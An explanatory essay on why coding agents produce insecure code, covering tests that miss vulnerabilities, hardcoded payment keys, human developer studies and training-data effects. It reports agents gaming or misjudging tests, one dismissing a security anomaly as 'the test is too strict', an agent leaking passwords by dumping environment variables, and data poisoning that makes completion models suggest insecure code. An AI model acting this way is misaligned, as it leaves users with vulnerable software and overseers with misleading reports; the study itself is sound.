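# Why pressure to finish the task leads coding agents to write insecure code

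## Why code can pass every test and still be insecure

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests its work to complete a programming task. Coding agents now write a good deal of ordinary software, and most of it works, but much less of it is secure. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner never intended, such as reveal a customer list. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading agents on 450 tasks built from real vulnerabilities, and even the best agent wrote code that both worked and withstood attack on only about a quarter of the tasks.

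Pressure to finish may explain why some code passes its tests but is still insecure. An agent that has to make a set of tests pass may take an insecure shortcut, a choice that gets the task working with less effort than the secure option. But agents can also write insecure code for reasons that have little to do with pressure, and the finished code often looks the same either way.

### From request to patch

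A language model on its own only produces text. According to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), it becomes an agent when it is given tools for reading and editing a project's files, and usually a general tool for running any command-line program. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished. The result is a patch, a set of changes to the project's repository (its files and the history of every change to them).

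In one run that Wu and colleagues recorded, the model Kimi-K3 worked carefully by ordinary standards but still wrote insecure code. It had to rebuild a missing file that a Java application used to import data archives uploaded by users. The specification required the program to parse each entry in an archive as YAML, a common text format for structured data. The agent read eleven other files for context, wrote a 207-line class, compiled the project and wrote its own test, which it expanded from 27 checks to 33 after finding and fixing a bug with corrupt archives. The code passed all 14 of the benchmark's hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests, because the agent had called the YAML parser with its default settings, which let an uploaded file name Java classes for the parser to create. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the parser's safe mode on the same task and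 passed every test.

An agent's coding habits come partly from the text its model learned from and partly from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. A common score for programming tasks is a test-passing reward, based on the functional tests that the code passes. Suppose that five of eight attempts pass, and that four of those five contain the same security hole. Training reinforces all five equally, because the score doesn't distinguish the one without the hole from the other four. Whether training on such rewards makes agents less secure in practice is an empirical question.

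### Two kinds of test

A functional test checks whether a program does what was asked on ordinary inputs, while a security test attacks the running program and checks whether the attack succeeds. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that writes messages to a log. The functional test sends the message "Hello, World!" and checks the format of the resulting log line. If the program copies a user's text into the log unaltered, a message containing a line break can forge a second entry. "Hello, World!" contains no line break, so the test passes whether or not the program has this weakness.

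That weakness is CWE-117 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard numbered catalogue of types of software weakness, which the American non-profit MITRE publishes. The same papers also use CVE numbers, which look similar but identify one particular vulnerability in one particular product.

Code can pass every functional test and still be insecure partly because functional tests check only a sample of inputs. Sampling is a sensible way to test functionality, because ordinary users will send inputs much like those in the sample. But a security requirement must hold for *every* input an attacker can send, and a single exception breaks it. Even a rare exception matters, because attackers look for inputs that normal traffic would never produce.

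*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that passed its tests without fixing the vulnerability. The original code built a shell command from external input, which allowed an attacker to insert their own commands. The agent added a check on the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the shell call in place. The patch passed because the available tests used only harmless inputs. A static analyser, a program that searches source code for insecure patterns without running it, still flagged the call. The study used GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old and weak model, but the tests' failure to catch the vulnerability didn't depend on the model's strength.

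Security also often requires a program to refuse to do something, while functional tests mostly check that it does something. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), the model Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs that reassemble network messages from fragments. Each passed the full public test suite, yet 8 of 9 attacks succeeded against two of them and 6 of 7 against the third. The programs sorted and joined the fragments without checking whether they overlapped, although the protocol notes given to the model included a rule about overlaps. Under another set-up, the same model wrote programs that drop overlapping fragments, and 2 of 27 attacks succeeded against them.

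Often the security rule isn't written down at all. A request for a customer search page will say what the page should find, but probably not which customers' records a given employee may see. Wu and colleagues sorted their tasks by the kind of defence each needed. The agents did best on memory safety, where the necessary check, such as whether an index is within the array, belongs in the lines being written. They almost never wrote secure code for tasks that required deciding which data to withhold or which network addresses to refuse. Even a skilled coder can't work out such a rule from the specification alone, because it depends on who will use the program and who will attack it.

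Security tests also cover only a sample of possible attacks, so a program that passes them may still be vulnerable to others. A program that does nothing passes every security test. For this reason, the most useful single figure is the functional-and-secure rate, the share of tasks on which the code passes both the functional and the security tests. If Fᵢ is 1 when the code for task i passes its functional tests and 0 otherwise, and Sᵢ is the same for its security tests, the rate over N tasks is the sum of Fᵢ × Sᵢ divided by N.

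### The payment key

Suppose a small shop asks a coding agent to add card payments to its website and make the integration test pass. An integration test is a functional test that runs several parts of a system together. Here, those parts are the shop's code and the payment company's API, the interface through which other programs send it requests. The payment company recognises the shop by a secret key. This key is a secret, meaning a credential (a password, API key or token) that gives access to a system.

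*Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?* (Liang and Ho) describes a benchmark that the payment company Stripe built from realistic tasks like this one. Each agent got a working code base, databases and test keys, and automated graders then tested the finished software. In one kind of task, the grader checked Stripe's own records for a successful test payment. That check confirms that the payment went through, but its result would be the same wherever in the project the key was stored.

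The agent has three obvious places to put the key. It can write the key into the source code, which makes it an inlined secret. It can have the code read the key from an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Or it can use a secrets manager, a separate service that keeps secrets encrypted and releases them only to programs with permission.

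| Where the key is | Work involved | Integration test | If the repository becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | One line | Passes at once | Anyone can copy the key, from the current files or from the history |
| Environment variable | One line, plus setting the variable on every machine that runs the code | Passes where someone has set the variable, fails elsewhere | Readers see the variable's name, and the key only if a settings file holding it went in too |
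| Secrets manager | An account, an access rule, a client library and code to fetch the key | Passes once all of these work | Readers see the name of the secret and need separate permission to fetch it |

The first row is the best choice by the only measure the agent has been given, because it takes the least work and has the fewest ways to fail. MITRE's *CWE-798*, the catalogue entry for hard-coded credentials, makes the same point with a line of Java that contains a database password. The code runs successfully, and anyone who can read it has the password.

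The harm comes later and falls on the shop. Someone with the key can pose as the shop's software, commit fraud, order payouts or change the account's settings, according to Stripe's *Protecting against compromised API keys*. There is also little time to notice the leak. In an experiment reported in *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus put a decoy key for Amazon's cloud service in each of 75 private repositories, then made the repositories public for between one minute and twelve hours. The first use of a key came after six minutes. Of 139 uses by outsiders, 38 came after the repository was private again, so hiding the file does not undo the leak. Nearly all the uses only checked that a key still worked, and Codatus sells monitoring for this kind of accident. However, Pack's *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?* (2024) also reports that strangers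 tried a decoy key within minutes of its being posted on GitHub.

Both experiments used cloud keys. Payment keys may attract different attackers, but they also leak. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) scanned about ten million websites and found 277 working Stripe keys in pages that any visitor could read. Across all the services they checked, exposed credentials had been public for an average of twelve months.

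Stripe issues separate test keys for its sandbox, where no real money moves, so an agent that hardcodes one does little immediate harm. But the shop will eventually need to take real payments, and the quickest way to do that is to paste the live key over the test key. Stripe's *Best practices for managing secret API keys* tells customers to use a key management system and to keep keys out of source repositories, including private ones.

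The other two rows are safer, but the key can still leak. Any other program running under the same account can read an environment variable. OSV's *MAL-2026-10592* (2026) records a malicious package called "stripedev" that reads about sixty such variables when it is installed, including Stripe's. A secrets manager protects the key only until something fetches it, and an agent that has seen the key can leave copies in unexpected places. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in local settings files that the coding agent Claude Code had written and that were in public repositories. A shop could have leaked its key the same way even if its source code was clean.

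### Four causes

If the agent hardcodes the key, at least four different things could have led it to do so, and they call for different remedies. Words like "knowing" are shorthand here for what the agent writes under other instructions and what its logs contain, both of which an observer can check.

An agent may write insecure code because it does not know the secure method. Pack became interested in leaked keys after making this kind of mistake as a first-year student. He put an email password in a script and uploaded it to GitHub because his programming class had not taught any other way. An agent that lacks this knowledge will write insecure code even when the user explicitly asks for secure code.

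The agent may also know the secure method but not think of security at all. The request mentioned payments and a test, but not who might read the file. If this is the cause, a short reminder is enough to change the result. Wu and colleagues, whose security experts audited 20 failed runs per model, found that Kimi-K3 tended to treat the specification as exhaustive and leave out anything it did not state.

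Knowingly taking the easier route is different from failing to notice a problem. A contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published cloud keys and plaintext passwords on GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the account's logs show someone turned off the default setting that blocks such uploads. Whoever did that must have seen the warning. The contractor's motive is less clear, though one investigator guesses that the repository was a handy way to move files between a work laptop and a home computer. The closest equivalent in an agent is a log in which the problem comes up and the agent carries on anyway. The audit found this in Kimi-K3 as well. When its own tests turned up a security anomaly, it would reason that "the test is too strict" and leave the code unchanged.

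The last cause is gaming the tests. For a model in training, this is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The shop's agent would be gaming if it wrote code that reports a successful payment whenever the order number matches the test's, without contacting the payment company. Inlining the key is not gaming in this sense, because the payment really does go through and the test doesn't check the key. Security tests can also be gamed. Wu and colleagues' experts found that many tests in the collection they started from inspected the text of the source code, so a vulnerable program could pass if it contained the right comments. They rewrote the tests, having found that agents could game them but not that any had.

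In practice, the causes are hard to tell apart. Liang and Ho saw some agents test an upgraded payment system with a nonexistent customer number, get an error, and conclude that the system was working. These agents seem to have misunderstood what a test is for, though their behavior could also be mistaken for gaming.

### What "pressure" can mean

Pressure can come from the user's wording, as when a shop owner adds that the site goes live in an hour and the agent should do whatever it takes.

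Pressure can also come from an obstacle in the task. If nobody has set a required environment variable, the integration test keeps failing until the agent asks for help or finds a workaround. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports that an agent doing a routine code review could not find its configuration file, read out all the variables on the machine instead, and leaked live passwords. Failing tests can be a similar obstacle. *When Talk Isn't Code* reports that attacks on web-server code written by the model MiniMax-2.5 succeeded 25% of the time when the model worked without tests, and 42% of the time when it could run tests and repair its code until they passed. The figure was 25% again in a third set-up, and these results cover only one model and one protocol, so they show that the effect can happen but give little evidence of how common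 it is.

The third sense of pressure is the training reward. It acted months before the shop's owner typed anything, and it leaves no trace in the conversation. Researchers can change a user's wording between runs, and they can remove an obstacle by setting the missing variable and restarting the agent. But to see what the reward did, they have to compare versions of a model that were trained differently, which few people outside the companies that build the models can do.

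## What studies of human developers found

People wrote working but insecure programs long before coding agents did, without being trained on a reward for passing tests. Where people make the same insecure choices as agents, that reward can't be a necessary cause. People are also easier to study than a model's training, because researchers can divide volunteers into groups at random, change one condition, record their screens and interview them afterwards.

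### Copying code that works

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) tested whether the sources developers consult for help affect the security of their code. Their 54 participants, most of them students, worked on the same half-finished Android app. One group could use only the official Android documentation, another only Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers), a third only two books, and the last anything on the web. Participants had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks. Every task had at least one secure and one insecure solution, and the researchers checked beforehand that each source contained a secure one. The instructions did not mention security.

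| Permitted source | Working solutions | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two books | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 |

The Stack Overflow group finished 67% of its tasks and the documentation group only 40%, so a functional test would rank the Stack Overflow group far ahead. Of the code that worked, 51% was secure in the Stack Overflow group and 86% in the documentation group. Each group had about 52 tasks and produced 18 solutions that both worked and were secure, or about 35%. The Stack Overflow group had 14 more working solutions than the documentation group, and also 14 more insecure ones. This suggests that Stack Overflow helped people finish, insecurely, tasks they would otherwise have left unfinished, rather than making the code they would have finished anyway less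 secure.

The trade-off was avoidable. The readers of the two books finished almost as large a share of their tasks as the Stack Overflow group, and 73% of their working code was secure.

In one task, an app had to connect to a server over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. A server proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that ties its name to a cryptographic key. The certificate in the experiment carried the wrong name, so the connection failed with an error. A participant could write an exception for that one name, or insist that the app's owner get a correct certificate. Accepting every certificate also removes the error, but it is insecure because an attacker on the same wireless network can then pose as the server and read whatever the app sends. Twenty participants mentioned security while thinking aloud during this task, and nine of them later gave it up as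 too difficult or too slow for a study.

Professional experience helped participants finish tasks but made little difference to how secure their solutions were. The 14 participants who worked or had recently worked as programmers completed an average of 2.8 of the four tasks, compared with 2.1 for the rest. On average, 69% of a professional's working solutions were secure, compared with 66% for the others. Fourteen people are too few to rule out a real difference in security.

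In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) looked for signs of such copying in published software. They extracted security-related code from Android discussions on Stack Overflow, labelled part of it by hand and trained a classifier on those labels. The classifier marked 1,161 snippets as insecure. They then searched 1.3 million free Android apps for code with the same structure and found at least one insecure snippet in 15% of them.

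Most of that 15% comes from one snippet, which replaces Android's certificate check with an insecure one and appeared in 180,388 apps. All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of those studied. The study is therefore strong evidence that one insecure snippet can spread very widely, but weaker evidence about copying in general. A match also doesn't prove that a developer copied the code from Stack Overflow, because the same lines could have reached both Stack Overflow and the app from a third place. Fischer and colleagues think Stack Overflow is the likely source, partly because the snippets with more views appeared in more apps.

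Other users had posted warnings under the most copied snippet, and snippets with security warnings appeared in more apps than snippets without them. Popular posts get more warnings as well as more copying, so this doesn't show that warnings encourage copying. Insecure answers with a warning had about 16,500 views on average, against 10,000 for those without. But the warnings didn't stop people from copying code that solved the problem that had brought them to the site.

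### Why broken encryption passes its tests

Certificate checks are one of several parts of cryptography that programmers often get wrong. In 2013 Egele, Brumley and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, automatically checked 11,748 Android apps that used cryptographic APIs, the ready-made functions for encrypting and protecting data. They found at least one mistake in 10,327 of them, or 88%. A typical mistake in Java takes three lines:

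```java
Cipher cipher = Cipher.getInstance("AES");
cipher.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, key);
byte[] encrypted = cipher.doFinal(message);
```

The first line selects AES, a standard and sound cipher. But AES encrypts only 16 bytes at a time, and the line doesn't specify how to handle a longer message. Java defaults to ECB (electronic codebook) mode, which encrypts each 16-byte block separately with the same key, so identical blocks in the message produce identical encrypted blocks.

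Suppose a clinic encrypts each patient's diagnosis this way, and each diagnosis fits in one block. Someone who steals the database without the key can still see which patients have the same diagnosis. If they know what one patient has, they know it for everyone in that group.

The obvious functional test encrypts a message, decrypts the result and compares it with the original. ECB passes this test for every possible message, because decryption always reverses encryption. A tester could have caught the forged log entry in the earlier example by trying one more input, a message with a line break. To catch ECB, the tester would need a different test that encrypts the same message twice and fails if the results match, and few people would write that test unless they already knew about the weakness.

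Egele and colleagues judged apps by the guarantees that cryptographers normally expect. One of these is indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. The attacker picks two messages of equal length and receives the encryption of one of them, chosen by coin toss. If the encryption is good, the attacker's chance of guessing which message it was is not noticeably better than 1/2. Against ECB, the attacker can guess correctly every time by submitting one message made of two identical blocks and another made of two different blocks, then checking whether the first two encrypted blocks match.

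The remedy is to mix a fresh random value, called an initialisation vector or IV, into each encryption, so that the same message comes out differently each time. This gives the programmer more to get wrong, because the program has to generate the IV, store it with the encrypted message and supply it again for decryption. If the program loses the IV, decryption fails, and so does the functional test. A constant IV avoids this failure, but identical messages again produce identical results. Fischer and colleagues found snippets on Stack Overflow whose IV was a row of zeros. Code that uses ECB or a constant IV passes the functional test, while an unfinished attempt at the secure version fails it.

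The 88% figure should be treated with some caution. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2022) noted that studies reporting misuse in 87% to 96% of Android apps with cryptographic code had not examined whether the findings were valid or how severe they were. Using a broken hash function to protect a password is a serious problem, but using it only to label files in a cache may not be a problem at all.

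Researchers at Columbia University later tested 1,780 popular apps with Crylogger, a tool that observes apps as they run. Every app broke at least one of the tool's 26 rules, and 820 had an encryption key written into the code, according to SoS-VO's *Popular Android Apps Are Rife With Cryptographic Vulnerabilities*. The researchers then reverse-engineered 28 of the apps by hand and found that 14, half of this small sample, were open to attack. Some of those were open only to an attacker who already had extra privileges on the phone, as reported in Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities*. When researchers use a static analyser to count weaknesses in code written by agents, the count can likewise include weaknesses that attackers can't exploit.

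Cryptography APIs are part of the problem. In *Jumping Through Hoops*, Nadi, Krüger and colleagues studied 100 online posts and 100 repositories and surveyed 48 developers to find out why Java programmers struggle with cryptography. Developers found the APIs too low-level. Someone who wants to encrypt a file has to choose a cipher, a mode and a padding scheme, and may not know that the choice matters or even that they are relying on a default.

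*Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017) tested how the choice of API affects security. In the study, 256 Python developers recruited from GitHub did common encryption tasks, each with one of five libraries. Simpler libraries helped them write secure code. A developer who writes "AES" without knowing that the library may default to ECB, an insecure mode, isn't deliberately taking a shortcut and would probably make the same mistake with an extra week.

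### Security that nobody asked for

In the encryption examples, someone had asked for encryption. But clients who commission a sign-up page may not say how it should store passwords, so researchers have used that task to study what developers do when nobody mentions security.

A website can check passwords without storing them. It stores a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, and compares it with the hash of what the user types at the next login. Careful developers also add a salt, a random value for each user, so that two people with the same password have different hashes. They use a deliberately slow function such as bcrypt, which makes it slow to guess passwords by trying them all. If a site stores passwords as plain text instead, login works just as well for users, but anyone who steals the database can read their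 passwords.

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues asked 20 computer science students to write the registration code for a university's social network, and told half of them to store the passwords securely. The students who weren't told this all stored the passwords as plain text. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018) extended the experiment to 40 students, reusing some of the earlier data. Only 2 of the 20 students without the instruction attempted a secure solution, compared with 14 of the 20 who received it.

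In the 2018 experiment, every student who copied code handed in a secure solution, according to *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026). This result differs from those of the Android studies because what people copied seems to have depended on the problem they were trying to solve. A student who searches for how to store a password securely will find examples that use hashing, while a developer who searches for a certificate error will find ways to suppress it.

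Students in a laboratory might care less about security than people doing paid work, so Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, hired freelance developers online for the same task, paying them either €100 or €200. The freelancers behaved much like the students, and significantly fewer stored passwords securely when they were not asked to than when they were. Sophos News (2019), published by a security company, reports that only 15 of the 43 developers used a salt and that 16 had obviously copied code from the web.

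Yardim and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with 80 new freelancers, who could use AI assistants. They randomly assigned the freelancers to four groups of 20 that differed only in their instructions, and scored each program's password storage from 0 to 7, with 6 as the industry standard. They then asked anyone whose program stored passwords in plain text to revise it to store them securely.

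| Instruction at the start | Plain text at first | Mean score at first | Mean score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use an AI tool | 17 of 20 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store the password securely | 3 of 20 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 6 of 20 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

(For the last group the study's text gives 7, but its list of individual submissions gives 6.)

One sentence in the instructions cut the number of plain-text submissions from 15 to 3. The revisions are more informative because they come from the same people working on the same program. Of the 41 freelancers who had submitted plain text, 35 revised their code when asked. In the group that started with no instruction, the median score rose from 0 to 6. Evidently, most of these developers could write secure storage, with whatever help they looked up, and hadn't done so because nobody had asked them to.

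Some developers stored passwords insecurely because they lacked knowledge. The six who declined to revise their programs had all used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. Several insisted that the passwords were already encrypted, and a reminder can't help much when a developer believes that. A few others revised their programs but used Base64 or an outdated hash function.

People also judged their own habits poorly. Of the 40 freelancers who received the security instruction, 31 said afterwards that they would have stored the passwords securely without it. But only six of the 40 who didn't receive it handed in hashed passwords at first. Freelancers were assigned to the groups at random, so most of those 31 were probably wrong. An agent's explanation for an insecure choice deserves at least as much doubt.

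### Deadlines, pay and obstacles

There is little controlled evidence that deadlines cause insecure code. None of the experiments above gave one group less time than another. The closest evidence comes from Acar and colleagues, who observed that participants who could use any source spent some time reading the official documentation, then often pasted in code from Stack Overflow as the time limit approached. This fits the idea that a deadline makes people use whatever code works. But everyone had the same limit, and participants might have turned to Stack Overflow after the documentation even if they had a whole afternoon.

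The password studies suggest that developers can write insecure code even without a tight deadline. Yardim and colleagues advertised a task of up to eight hours, and four of the freelancers whose first submissions stored passwords in plain text spent less than an hour and three quarters on it. The fee was fixed, so they had no financial reason to use the remaining time.

Naiakshina and colleagues also found no effect on secure password storage from doubling the fee. Both fees paid for a working registration page, however it stored passwords, so the result is compatible with lack of effort causing insecure code. An experiment that paid a bonus for secure storage would be a much better test of incentives.

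The effect of obstacles is easier to see, because screen recordings show what people tried before they gave up. In a separate laboratory study, Yardim and colleagues watched 21 students do the password task. One student, who had been told to use an AI tool and to store the password securely, asked ChatGPT about hashing. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt with a salt and supplied secure code. The student had trouble importing the bcrypt library, then told ChatGPT that adding libraries was impossible and asked for another way to hash a password. The new answer used SHA-256, which is much too fast for passwords, without a salt, and scored 2 out of 7.

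Another student in the same group also passed over bcrypt to avoid an external library and accepted SHA-256 with a salt. Yardim and colleagues concluded from the recordings that the students made these changes because of import errors, not because they believed the task prohibited libraries. These students had the secure option on the screen and dropped it because it was hindering their work, which is very close to what "insecure shortcut" means for an agent. This evidence comes from only a couple of people, though, and no comparison group had a library that installed without trouble.

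In a third case, a student with no security instruction asked ChatGPT about checking passwords. The answer mentioned bcrypt among several functional suggestions, and the student adopted every suggestion except bcrypt. In the interview, the student said they hadn't been aware of security and that they would have stored the password securely in a company. Even with a recording and an interview, it's difficult to tell whether the student overlooked the suggestion or decided against it.

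Some developers also fail to address security because they leave it until last. Only 8 of the 21 students got the registration page working, and two of the students given a security instruction said they never got far enough to deal with it. This suggests that a shortage of time would harm security mainly because developers would run out of time before reaching it. Testing this would require varying both the time limit and the security instruction in the same experiment.

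### When the developers had AI assistants

Early experiments on AI assistants had conflicting results. Perry and colleagues gave 47 students and professional developers security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. According to Yardim and colleagues, participants with an assistant built on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002 wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Those who distrusted the assistant and wrote precise requests wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities. Asare and colleagues had 25 students solve programming problems with GitHub Copilot, which appeared to improve security on the more complex problem.

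In the 2024 study of freelancers, an instruction to use an AI tool made no detectable difference to password security. Freelancers randomly assigned to receive both that instruction and one to store passwords securely did slightly worse than those given only the security instruction, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. In the group given both instructions, all 13 who reported using AI hashed the passwords, while six of the seven who did not use it stored them in plain text. This comparison is less fair than the one between the randomly assigned groups, because those seven had chosen to ignore one instruction and were probably more likely to ignore the other.

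Yardim and colleagues also credit AI assistance for scores being higher in 2024 than in 2019, when the mean first score was 0.4 without a security instruction and 1.8 with one. This explanation is plausible for the instructed group but doesn't fit the uninstructed group well, because three of the four people in that group who hashed the passwords from the start had not used AI. The two experiments also recruited from different freelance platforms, five years apart.

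These results disagree less when we account for what the participants asked for. An assistant asked how to save a user record will write code that does that. The same assistant is likely to use bcrypt if the request includes the word "securely", because password storage is a standard problem with a well-known answer. Perry and colleagues' participants faced less familiar tasks, and those who specified what they needed did better. The age of the tools also matters. Codex was an early code model, ChatGPT in 2024 was much stronger, and current agents are far stronger than either. Because the tasks, tools and participants all changed from one experiment to the next, nobody can say how much each contributed to the different results.

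Across the password studies, with and without AI, people rarely raised security themselves, and those who had an assistant rarely asked it about security.

### What carries over to agents

A freelancer on a fixed fee and a model trained with a reward for passing tests have similar incentives. The fee or reward is the same whether the program hashes passwords or stores them as plain text, but the secure program takes more work and has more ways to fail. Studies of human developers show that insecure code is common under these incentives, even among people who can write more secure code.

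Lack of knowledge probably explains less of agents' insecure code than of people's. Several of the freelancers thought Base64 was encryption, while ChatGPT in 2023 mentioned hashing and salting to students who hadn't asked about security.

Fatigue and worry apply even less well to coding agents. A student who has struggled with a database for six hours wants to go home, and a freelancer who finishes early can take another job. A coding agent doesn't tire and gains no free time by finishing early. It may have a limit on its number of steps or the amount of text it can process, but a sentence such as "the site goes live in an hour" changes neither. If that sentence makes its code less secure, the cause must be something the model learned, perhaps from how people write and behave when they are in a hurry.

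Language models learned to program largely from code written by people, including people like those in these experiments. So the fact that agents and humans make similar mistakes is not independent evidence that similar incentives caused them. An agent that turns off a certificate check may be choosing the easiest way to get past an error, as Acar and colleagues' participants did, or it may be repeating a snippet that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

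## How agents copy insecure code from training data and repositories

A language model can learn to write insecure code without any reward for passing tests. The first stage of its training, called pretraining, only teaches it to predict text, including published code. If that code is often insecure, the model's own code will be too. A coding agent can also copy insecure code that it reads in the project it is working on.

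### Learning to predict public code

During pretraining, the model reads part of a file and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Training then raises the probability of the text that came next. For a context c, let q(x|c) be the share of training examples in which x comes next, and let p(x|c) be the model's probability for x. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss, −Σ q(x|c) log p(x|c), summed over every possible x. This loss is smallest when p equals q, so the ideal model reproduces the frequencies in its data.

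Suppose 70 of every 100 password-hashing functions in the training data use MD5, a fast and outdated hash, and the other 30 use bcrypt. A model that has learned these proportions exactly will use MD5 about 70% of the time. If the surrounding software always picks the most probable continuation, the model will use MD5 every time. The training loss doesn't depend on whether the passwords are safe. Real models match their data only roughly, and later stages of training change the probabilities.

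*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) looked for such habits in GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested completions as a programmer typed. Copilot ran on Codex, a family of models that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on code from GitHub. The researchers gave Copilot 89 unfinished programs, each easy to complete in a vulnerable way, and about 40% of the 1,689 completed programs were vulnerable. They chose risky situations on purpose, so the rate for ordinary code may well be lower. When Copilot wrote code for storing passwords, it often used MD5, which programmers once considered secure and which still appears in old public code.

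Models that learn from the same public code should make similar mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors at similar rates. Shared training data would explain the overlap in errors, but so might similar training methods.

Experiments that change the training data are better evidence. The same paper describes one in which researchers added a handful of crafted files to a code-completion model's training data, and the model then suggested insecure code. Training examples can therefore cause insecure suggestions, at least when someone designs them to. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) trained one model on code without detectable vulnerabilities and another on the unfiltered collection, and concluded that secure training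 data is important for making assistants reliable. However, a filter can only remove flaws that its detector recognises.

A model can also learn to leave out a check that most programmers leave out, such as a check for integer overflow. To store a list of records, a C program allocates memory equal to the number of records times the size of each. On a 32-bit system, that product wraps around to zero at 2³². If each record takes 16 bytes and an attacker asks for 2²⁸ + 1 of them, the true product is 2³² + 16, but the program allocates only 16 bytes. It then writes the records far past the end of that memory. A functional test with three records still passes because the product is too small to overflow.

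*Broken by Default* (2026) reports that models consistently left out the guard against this overflow, and that asking them for secure code made no measurable difference on these tasks. It suggests that the models learned the habit from public C code, most of which lacks the guard. That explanation is reasonable but untested, because the experiment varied the prompt rather than the training data.

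*Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) traces a piece of file-handling code that appears many times on GitHub. The code allows path traversal, in which an attacker puts "../" in a file name to reach files outside the intended folder. When the researchers asked popular chatbots for code to do the same job, 76 of 80 answers had the flaw. Even when they asked for secure code, 56 of 80 had it. Some of these chatbots, including GPT-3.5, are now very old.

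### Old and new mistakes in cryptography

Researchers have looked for the same cryptography mistakes in code written by models and by people, which makes it a good area for comparing the two. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) gave models 12 kinds of Java task involving encryption or secure connections, without mentioning security in the prompt. Among the programs that compiled and used the required API, 58.5% of Llama-3.3-70B's and 36.6% of GPT-5.5's contained at least one known misuse. An earlier study that introduced the same tasks found misuse in around 70% of ChatGPT's programs.

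The mistakes were concentrated in certain tasks. Every valid Llama program for checking a certificate or a server's name contained a misuse, but none of its digital signature programs did. GPT-5.5 also made no detected mistakes with signatures, but it often went wrong when deriving an encryption key from a password, which needs a random salt and many rounds of hashing. The request mentioned neither, and the program runs just as well with a constant salt and too few rounds.

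*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found flaws in 74.2% of the Python programs they wrote without security guidance. The most common flaws were failures of authentication, the step that lets a program detect changes to an encrypted message. Mistakes with keys and initialisation vectors were also common. GPT-4o judged the programs and was about 86% accurate on a sample that people checked. It counted a missing protective step as a flaw, so the 74.2% depends heavily on how strictly flaws were defined.

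*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) found fewer of the classic mistakes. Three older models generated 240 encryption programs in Rust, of which only 56 compiled. One of the 56 contained a hardcoded key, and another reused a nonce, a number that a program must use only once with each key. The study reports vulnerabilities in 57% of the compiled programs, but that figure comes mostly from a less serious problem. Those programs stop abruptly when decryption fails, so an attacker could crash them with a malformed message.

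The newer kind of mistake appeared in the 184 programs that didn't compile, 41.3% of which called functions that don't exist, such as "Nonce::generate()". The name is plausible, as one would expect from a model that has learned how such libraries usually look but hasn't learned this one exactly. Asking the models to explain first how to generate keys and nonces made the results worse, with only 4 of 60 programs compiling.

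| Mistake | In people's code | In models' code |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate check that doesn't protect the connection | One insecure snippet in 180,388 Android apps | Every valid Llama program for that task, according to Lu, Spero and colleagues |
| Encryption key in the source code | 820 of 1,780 popular apps | 1 of the 56 compiled programs that Elsayed and colleagues checked |
| Constant IV or reused nonce | Stack Overflow snippets with an IV of zeros | Among the common flaws that Manolov and colleagues found, and 1 of the 56 Rust programs |
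| Call to a function that doesn't exist | Not counted in these studies | 41.3% of the Rust programs that failed to compile |

The numbers in different columns measure different things, so they can't be used to compare models with people. Programs with any of the first three mistakes still work, which is how those mistakes remain in public code. An invented function stops the program from compiling, so it does no direct harm. But an agent that gets this error has to find another way to finish, and it might choose a less secure one, as some students did when they couldn't import bcrypt.

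In all these studies, researchers wrote the prompts. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) instead examined code from 82,843 real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and also found that its security was often inadequate.

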